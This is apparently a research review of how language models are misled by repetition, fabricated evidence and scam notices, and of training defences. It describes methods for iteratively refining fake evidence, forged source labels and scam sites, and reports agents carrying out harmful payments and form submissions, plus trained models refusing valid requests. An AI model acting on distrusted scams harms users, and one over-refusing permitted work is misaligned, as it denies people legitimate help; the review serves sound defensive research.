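Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did for every model, but it took more of them to change an answer. When Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer, it took an average of 1.67 paraphrases or 1.27 different documents.

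The comparison may also favour paraphrases. The average question has fewer than five documents on each side, while the test allowed up to ten paraphrases written by a language model. Three quarters of the web documents also contain only weak evidence, so if the paraphrased document was strong, its paraphrases could persuade a model better than several weak documents would.

Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained one document on each side. In that case, different documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, although paraphrases still had more influence on some smaller models. Search results on a disputed question often include both sides, so the one-sided test probably overstates the effect of repetition in those results.

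### Newer models differ

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models to separate the effect of repetition from that of new evidence. They repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, then replaced the passed-on report with a separate observation. Each column shows how many percentage points one step added to the share of choices for the supported claim.

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
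|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |

The first two steps add no evidence, so an ideal model would show no change until the third. GPT-5.4 came close to this. Repetition made GPT-6 Sol less likely to choose the claim, which is also an error, since repeating a claim doesn't make it less true. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave repetition some weight. Training against repetition bias would therefore help some current models, but others have little of it to correct.

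### Training a model to ignore repeats

Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B using distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model. The student starts identical to it, and training changes only a small set of added weights.

The training data comes from 12 of the 373 fictional entities and uses only newspapers and named people as sources. Of the 1,500 examples, 1,275 are for training and 225 for validation. Each example has two versions of a prompt. One shows two conflicting tables once each, and the other repeats one of them, chosen at random so that the model can't learn that the repeated claim is always the weaker one.

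The loss has two parts:

*L* = *λ* KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + (1 − *λ*) KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The first part keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to give the same answer with a repeated table as the teacher gave without one. The main text sets *λ* to 0.2, so the second part counts four times as much. The appendix gives 200, presumably by mistake, since that value would reward the student for being affected by repeats.

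Suppose the teacher gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 70%. When the other person's table appears twice, the untrained student's probability drops to 40%. The first part of the loss is zero because the two models are still identical, and the second is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.15. If training returns the student's probability to 70% with the repeat but lowers it to 60% without one, the loss is 0.004. The loss is zero when the student gives 70% in both cases.

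The small penalty for slipping may explain why the training needed a second stage. In that stage, Schuster and colleagues trained for 200 more steps on the first part alone, to preserve more of the original preferences. The whole process took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

### What the 79% reduction includes

The test used the other 361 entities, with government and social media sources that weren't in the student's training data. The figures are averages over seven training runs, in points.

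| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for government without repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first row and 78.3% in the second. Subtracting this effect from the preference for the government gives a rough estimate of the model's preference when the weaker claim appears twice. By this estimate, the original model favoured the repeated claim by about 30 points when it came from social media and 16 points when it came from a table with no source. Training restored the preference for the government, by about 2 points against social media and 12 against the table with no source.

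These gains reflect both fine-tuning and a credibility prompt, which gave the trained model instructions to identify the sources behind each option and assess them before deciding. The original model in the comparison had no such prompt. The prompt by itself reduced repetition bias in the Gemma models, though not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues report no result for the fine-tuned model without the prompt, so how much training contributed is unknown.

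The prompt may also explain why the preference for governments over social media nearly tripled. The loss trains the student to keep the original preferences, and the training data contained neither government nor social media sources. The claim that the method keeps "at least 72.5%" of original preferences is true for the first row, but the preference in the second row changed considerably.

The result also comes from a single model, which may be unusually sensitive to repetition. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four models the same post in five simulated news feeds and then asked for ratings. Only Gemma-3-4B had a clear increase specific to truth ratings. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated posts higher on other qualities too, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change.

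### Does this teach credibility?

The method preserves a preference the model already has. The training examples have no correct answer, because both versions of each fact are equally plausible and the target is whatever the teacher chose. If the teacher preferred anonymous accounts to newspapers, the same training would make that preference resistant to repetition.

This also makes the transfer to new sources less impressive, because a model can learn to skip a second identical table without knowing anything about governments or social media. In the test, however, this habit and the prompt together left most of the preference for government sources intact.

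If identical text is the only problem, software can remove the duplicates before the model reads them. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that this would work in their setting, but argue that removing duplicates from real collections is harder and should take the source into account. Metales and colleagues found that a standard duplicate detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by language models. A second detector, which checks whether a report adds new names, figures or quotations, caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, but only 17% of cases in which real news articles had drawn on the same source. Training would be most useful for these disguised copies, but Schuster and colleagues trained and tested only on exact copies.

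### Whether the preference deserves protection

Preferring official sources is a reasonable default for someone's date of birth, which a civil registry is more likely to have right than a stranger online, but it isn't a general rule. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that individuals from marginalised groups can be more credible than official accounts of their situation. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

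Khan et al. (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models and found that their preferences for particular real outlets can outweigh the content and persist despite prompts to avoid them. These preferences also help explain a left-leaning skew in the models' news recommendations. Distilling from such a model would preserve the skew along with any useful judgment.

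Source names are also easy to fake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the claim is unauthenticated. A model that reliably trusts text labeled "Civil Registry" will also trust a forgery with that label. Before training a model to keep its preference for certain sources, a developer should therefore check that the preference is justified and that the source names are authentic.

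### When repeated reports are evidence

Ignoring repetition completely can also be wrong. If a laboratory measures something three times and gets the same result, the second and third measurements add evidence even though they share a source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence repeated reports add when each report is right 65% of the time. Three matching reports from one source count as much as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports are copies.

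Models were then instructed to count each source once. When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated, but it improved them when the reports were copies.

Medicine has a similar problem, because several papers may report on one clinical trial. Reviewers are supposed to link those papers while keeping the useful information in each. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models give such papers too much combined weight even when they recognise the shared trial.

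Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models to make this distinction. Their prompts state how often each source has been right and whether each report is a new observation or passes on an old one. The training targets come from probability theory instead of a teacher model, so they do teach how much a source should count. One part of the loss penalises the model for changing its answer when a report adds nothing, and another penalises it for responding too little or too much to new evidence.

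After eight reports that only repeated old information, the answer from Qwen3-4B trained with the full method had drifted 91% less than the answer from a version trained on the targets alone. Its error in responding to new evidence was also 41% lower, which matters because a model could avoid drift by ignoring everything new. In matched pairs that differed only in whether a report was a copy or a new observation, the answers from the version trained on the targets alone differed by about 3% of the correct amount, compared with 78% for the full method.

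The method depends on prompts that correctly identify every copy. Search results rarely do that, and the duplicate detectors that could supply the information miss most articles that a journalist has reworked from someone else's report.

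## Does training on invented falsehoods protect against real ones?

In most of these training sets, a program or a language model made up the falsehoods. Real falsehoods often come from people who want money or influence and reuse the stories that work. Preference training on mostly machine-made falsehoods helped a model resist mistaken Reddit posts, but the people who wrote those posts probably weren't trying to deceive anyone.

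*Beyond Belief* reports on two models trained on 249 invented false notices and then tested on real scam messages and false rumours. When the models had to rate each message's credibility first, training cut the rate of harmful actions by 50 percentage points in one model and 71 in the other. Without that step, the reductions were 21 and 50 points, and the 21-point result varied widely between training runs.

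### How convincing false evidence can be

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, built a test called MisBelief to measure how far models believe false claims backed by carefully prepared evidence. GPT-4.1 wrote the false claims at three levels of difficulty, starting from a real news article. For example, if the article reported that one wing of the city museum would close for repairs in March, an easy falsehood might be that the museum had burned down, and a hard one might be that the closure followed safety complaints.

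GPT-4.1 then produced the evidence in three roles. A planner drafted several pieces of evidence for the claim, such as an expert's statement or a leaked report. A reviewer looked for conflicts with widely known facts, and a refiner rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts while keeping the misleading story. The reviewer and refiner alternated for several rounds.

The tested models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). None had special training against false evidence. The table gives average ratings for the hard claims.

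| Model | Claim alone | With first drafts | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning first | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The first drafts of the fakes had little effect, and they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. Most of the increase in effect came from one round of revision. Fakes written in a single pass, as in NewsPollutedQA, may therefore be much weaker than those a patient attacker could produce. A model trained to reject first drafts may not learn to reject revised ones.

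Belief rose by an average of 93.0% across all models and difficulty levels. This figure is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so a small rise from a low rating looks large as a percentage. Easy claims had the biggest percentage rise, but their average rating only went from 1.33 to 2.86, still below the midpoint. Hard claims went from 2.13 to 3.76, or from disbelief to moderate belief.

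Wan and colleagues also asked the models 800 advice questions, such as whether the user needs a vaccination, with and without the false evidence. The evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's.

Another test used false claims from 16 existing collections of real misinformation, but the evidence added to them was still machine-made. After five rounds of revision, belief in the claims rose by an average of 87.3% in four models.

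Believing a false claim more after reading invented evidence for it can be reasonable. Human experts judged 89.5% of the invented evidence credible, and a reader with no other information should usually give some weight to credible evidence. The main tests include only false claims, so they can't show whether the models would have believed genuine evidence more.

This gap also makes it hard to judge the proposed defence, which involves no training. A second model describes the deceptive intent behind each piece of evidence, and the system puts that description first as a warning. GPT-5's belief in hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, but only to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B wrote them.

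To check that models can recognise intent, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the evidence as supporting or opposing the false claim, and it classified about 99% as supporting. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports that claim, so this check doesn't show that the defence can tell deception from honesty.

### Acting on messages the model distrusts

MisBelief mainly measures what models report believing. *Beyond Belief* measured both stated trust and actions. The researchers built 196 false notices from fictional organisations and paired each with a legitimate one. Of the false notices, 79 requested payments or login details, and 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed schedule or location.

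In the main version, the model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to take the action, and it could use simulated tools to submit a form, send a payment, share a message or add a calendar event. An action counted as harmful if the model called the tool with the details that would cause the loss.

The table gives the percentage of harmful actions under four conditions, followed by the percentage of legitimate requests the model carried out. The warning told the model that urgent notices about deadlines, accounts and fees are often fraudulent and that it should verify them independently.

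| Model | No rating | Rating first | Rating first, when rated 3 or lower | Rating first, with warning | Legitimate requests, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 63 | 53 | 96 → 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 73 | 79 | 99 → 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 67 | 52 | 99 → 92 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48 | 29 | 27 | 7 | 89 → 48 |

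Four of the five models acted on most of the notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. They also acted on 65% to 99% of the real attacks they rated 3 or lower. A lower stated rating therefore doesn't prove that a model has discounted a message.

The models took harmful actions 15 points more often on average when they were not asked for the rating, so a test that always asks for it may make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

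Compliance depended heavily on the type of action requested. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false request for payments or login details but carried out 48% of the false logistics requests, even though it gave those notices an average rating of only 1.70. Adding a meeting to a calendar looks harmless compared with the familiar danger of a password request.

Obedience to the user explains part of this. In one variation, the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and from 67% to 27% among notices rated 3 or lower. But the models also carried out fewer legitimate requests, by a similar proportion.

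Making the notices look more suspicious had less effect. The researchers added spelling mistakes, generic greetings and urgent wording while keeping the claims and requests the same. The average rating dropped by almost a full point, but harmful actions dropped by only 4.8 percentage points.

Newer models have the same problem on scam websites. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and tested six models that browse and act for a user. When asked whether a site was a scam, the models identified 88% to 100% of the scam sites and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the legitimate ones. But when the user only gave them a task, they completed the harmful step on 11% to 35% of the scam tasks.

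DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the largest gap. It recognised 98% of the scams when asked but was deceived 35% of the time during tasks, so it must have fallen for many scams it could recognise. An agent using one of the six models sent a $150 deposit to a private owner although, according to the site, the deposit wouldn't count towards the rental. Wu and colleagues found that some agents noticed suspicious terms but treated the user's request as permission to accept them.

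An agent may also lose track of a warning sign. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on pairs of harmful and harmless tasks. When the fact that made an action harmful was on the current page, the agents decided to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks. When they had read it in an email several screens earlier, they decided to stop in 2% to 14%. Agents can also know about risks in general but miss them in specific situations. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), agents correctly answered more than 98% of abstract questions about risky actions, but identified the risk in concrete situations 78.2% of the time.

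### Training on 249 invented notices

Because ratings and actions can differ so much, *Beyond Belief* trains actions directly. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. For a false notice, the target response uses no tool and explains that the message shows signs of being false or a scam. For a genuine notice, the target response carries out the request.

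One false notice announces that the fictional Brookfield University is closing for two weeks and that students must resubmit their financial aid applications by 5 p.m. or lose their funding. The matching genuine notice invites students to register for a volunteer fair. In both cases, the user asks the model to submit a form with the same student number.

The researchers also trained a control model on genuine notices only, with the same amount of training. They trained each version three times and tested it on 204 real attacks: 104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages. The first table gives the percentage of attacks on which each model took the harmful action.

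| Model and test | Untrained | Control | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 |

The second gives the percentage of 203 genuine requests that each model carried out correctly.

| Model and test | Untrained | Control | Trained on both kinds |
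|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 97.5 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 97.5 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The control model, trained only on genuine notices, became more dangerous than the untrained model because it had learned to do what it was asked nearly every time. A company could create the same problem by fine-tuning an assistant to use its tools without including examples of when to refuse.

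The control also shows that the false notices caused the improvement, since ordinary practice with the tools had the opposite effect. With a rating, Llama's drop was 69.9 points relative to the control, but this overstates what a developer would gain by training an existing model, because the drop relative to the untrained model was 50.2 points.

Protection was much weaker without the rating question, even though the training examples never included one. For Llama, the results also varied so much between runs that the 95% interval for the difference from the control runs from a 62-point drop to an 8-point rise. A developer could add the rating question to every request, but the trained Gemma carried out fewer genuine requests with the question (83.9%) than without it (99.0%).

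Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. The trained Gemma takes 71.3 fewer harmful actions per 100 attacks than the untrained one, but it fails on 13.6 more of every 100 genuine requests. If both mistakes are equally bad, training does more good than harm only when more than 16% of messages are attacks. If a harmful action is ten times as bad as a failed request, the threshold falls to about 2%. For Llama, the threshold is about 2% even when the two mistakes are equally bad.

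Giving the trained models a longer warning with invented examples cut harmful actions further, to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma. But it also cut genuine actions to 76.0% and 71.6%, so *Beyond Belief* advises against combining the warning with training.

### What the trained models may have learned

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the training notices, but the attacks came from outside sources. So a model couldn't have done well just by recognising GPT-4o's writing, as it could have in the Finetune-RAG test.

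However, GPT-4o wrote the legitimate notices in the test, one to match each attack, much as it had for the training set. The experiment therefore tests protection against real attacks, but it uses invented notices to test how often the models wrongly refuse legitimate messages. Real notices from banks, schools and tax offices could look more like scams, in which case the trained models would refuse more of them.

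The Brookfield pair shows why this could happen. The false notice has a deadline and a threat, and the genuine one has neither. If many pairs differ in this way, a model can learn to refuse anything urgent. It would then stop many scams, but it might also ignore a real deadline for financial aid.

The test was also favourable because the models had the same four tools as in training, and about three quarters of the training notices concerned consumer finance, technology, or disaster and health scams. Only 30 of the 50 fact-checked claims the researchers sampled gave a concrete instruction, so some of the attacks weren't typical scams. The researchers didn't test whether the training harmed the models' general abilities or how it would hold up against attackers who adapt to it.

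### General distrust or better discernment

Suppose a model rates four genuine and four false notices from 1 to 7, and trusts any notice rated 4 or higher. The table shows its original ratings and two ways they could change after training.

| | Genuine notices | False notices | Genuine trusted | False trusted | AUC | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7, 6, 4, 3 | 6, 4, 2, 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | −0.34 |
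| General distrust | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.34 |
| Better discernment | 7, 6, 4, 3 | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.84 | 0 |

The false notices get the same ratings in the last two rows, so a test that used only false notices would give the same result for both rows. In the second row, the model lowered every rating by one point, so it trusts fewer genuine notices as well as fewer false ones.

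A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve distinguishes these two changes. It plots the share of genuine notices trusted against the share of false ones trusted at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random genuine notice is rated higher than a random false one, with ties counting half. Before training, the genuine notice is rated higher in the equivalent of 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Lowering every rating by one point changes none of these comparisons, so the AUC stays the same. The effect is the same as raising the threshold from 4 to 5.

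The response criterion measures how sceptical the model is at its chosen threshold:

*c* = −½ [ *z*(share of genuine trusted) + *z*(share of false trusted) ]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes about 0.67 and 25% becomes about −0.67. A higher criterion *c* means more scepticism. A developer should want the AUC to rise, but the best value of *c* depends on how common falsehoods are and how much harm they do.

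*Beyond Belief* shows the difference between making a model more suspicious (a higher criterion) and making it better at telling the two kinds of text apart (a higher AUC). Adding examples of misleading text to Llama-3.1-8B's prompt raised its criterion by about 0.3 and barely changed its AUC. Adding an unrelated message that was no help in judging credibility had the same effect. For GPT-OSS-20B, an instruction to be sceptical raised the criterion by 1.36 and also raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.82.

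Language models wrote the supposedly misleading texts behind these scores, and another model kept the ones that seemed credible and likely to spread. When annotators checked 150 of them, they found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The AUC in this test therefore measures how well a model separates generated text from genuine public information. A developer who used such texts as "false" training examples would mostly teach the model to reject true statements.

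The 196 action notices are a separate set that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini generated to be false. The warning improved the AUC of all five models on this set, but Qwen3-14B still took the harmful action 97% of the time, so even a real improvement in discernment may not change what a model does.

People who learn to spot misinformation can also become generally more sceptical. In the online game *Bad News*, players practise the tricks of fake news, which is meant to protect them against it as a vaccine would. An earlier reanalysis of the game's studies found that, in all but two cases, the game made players more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) followed up one of the two exceptions with 150 Indian participants. The original study had shown all players one set of headlines before the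 game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. When half the players saw the sets in the opposite order, neither discernment nor scepticism changed significantly.

Seabrooke and colleagues point out that most people see more true news than false news, so an intervention that lowers trust in both would probably do harm overall. The same applies to a model whose search results are mostly accurate.

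### Proposals to immunize models

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the idea of vaccination to language models. Developers would collect claims that fact-checkers have debunked, label each as false, and pair it with a correction. They would then mix these pairs into ordinary fine-tuning data at a "dose" of 5% to 10%. The model would be trained to output the correction or a refusal, not to repeat the falsehood.

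This training target differs in an important way from the one in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, which trained a model to predict the false documents themselves. In that experiment, notices that a document was false did little to stop the model from absorbing plausible claims. Raza and colleagues also want developers to store the false claims separately, so that a data-handling mistake can't cause a model to learn them as facts.

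The experiment used four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, and 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs. On 200 false claims kept out of training, the average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by half a point.

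Larger doses gave smaller extra gains. In Mistral-7B, a 2% dose raised rejection from 47.5% to 64.5%, a 10% dose to 83.5%, and a 20% dose to 85.0%. The 20% dose also lowered the general knowledge score from 58.4% to 55.2%.

Protection carried over only partly to new subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. The untrained models rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of false claims overall, so training may account for only a small part of the political result.

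The rejection test uses only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. In the training data, the claims are all false and the true material consists of ordinary questions and answers, so a model could learn that any bare claim is probably wrong. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way might refuse to discuss vaccines even for legitimate educational purposes, but they leave studying such refusals to later work. Adding true claims in the same format to both the training data and the test would show whether the model has learned to tell true claims from false ones.

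The immunization experiments also leave out the condition that made MisBelief difficult, which was false claims with revised evidence. Most models in MisBelief rejected false claims that came without evidence, but began to accept them when they came with revised evidence.

Some researchers use the same metaphor for a different method. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports on a commentary by the Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, who recommend "inoculation prompting". Developers using this method explicitly ask a model to misbehave in controlled training settings, rather than showing it falsehoods with corrections.

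*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment that measured both transfer and unwanted refusals. The researchers asked models to explain why one drug was safer than another when both names referred to the same drug, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol. Although the models could match the names, GPT-4o mini wrote the false explanation in all 50 cases and Llama3-8B did so in 47.

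Fine-tuning on 300 false requests, with clear rejections as targets, also worked well on cancer drugs that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's rose from 30% to 99%. The training also helped with false requests about singers, writers and places. In every case, the model could use facts it already knew. It would have no such facts to use when judging a notice that a meeting has moved.

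The rejections weren't always well founded. GPT-4o mini gave the correct reason for 79 of its 100 rejections on cancer drugs, and Llama3-8B for 70 of its 99. After training, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests and Llama3-8B with only 12. Both refused more valid requests than they had before training, though Chen and colleagues describe the result as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. With only 20 requests, the rates are imprecise, and Llama3-8B's true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.
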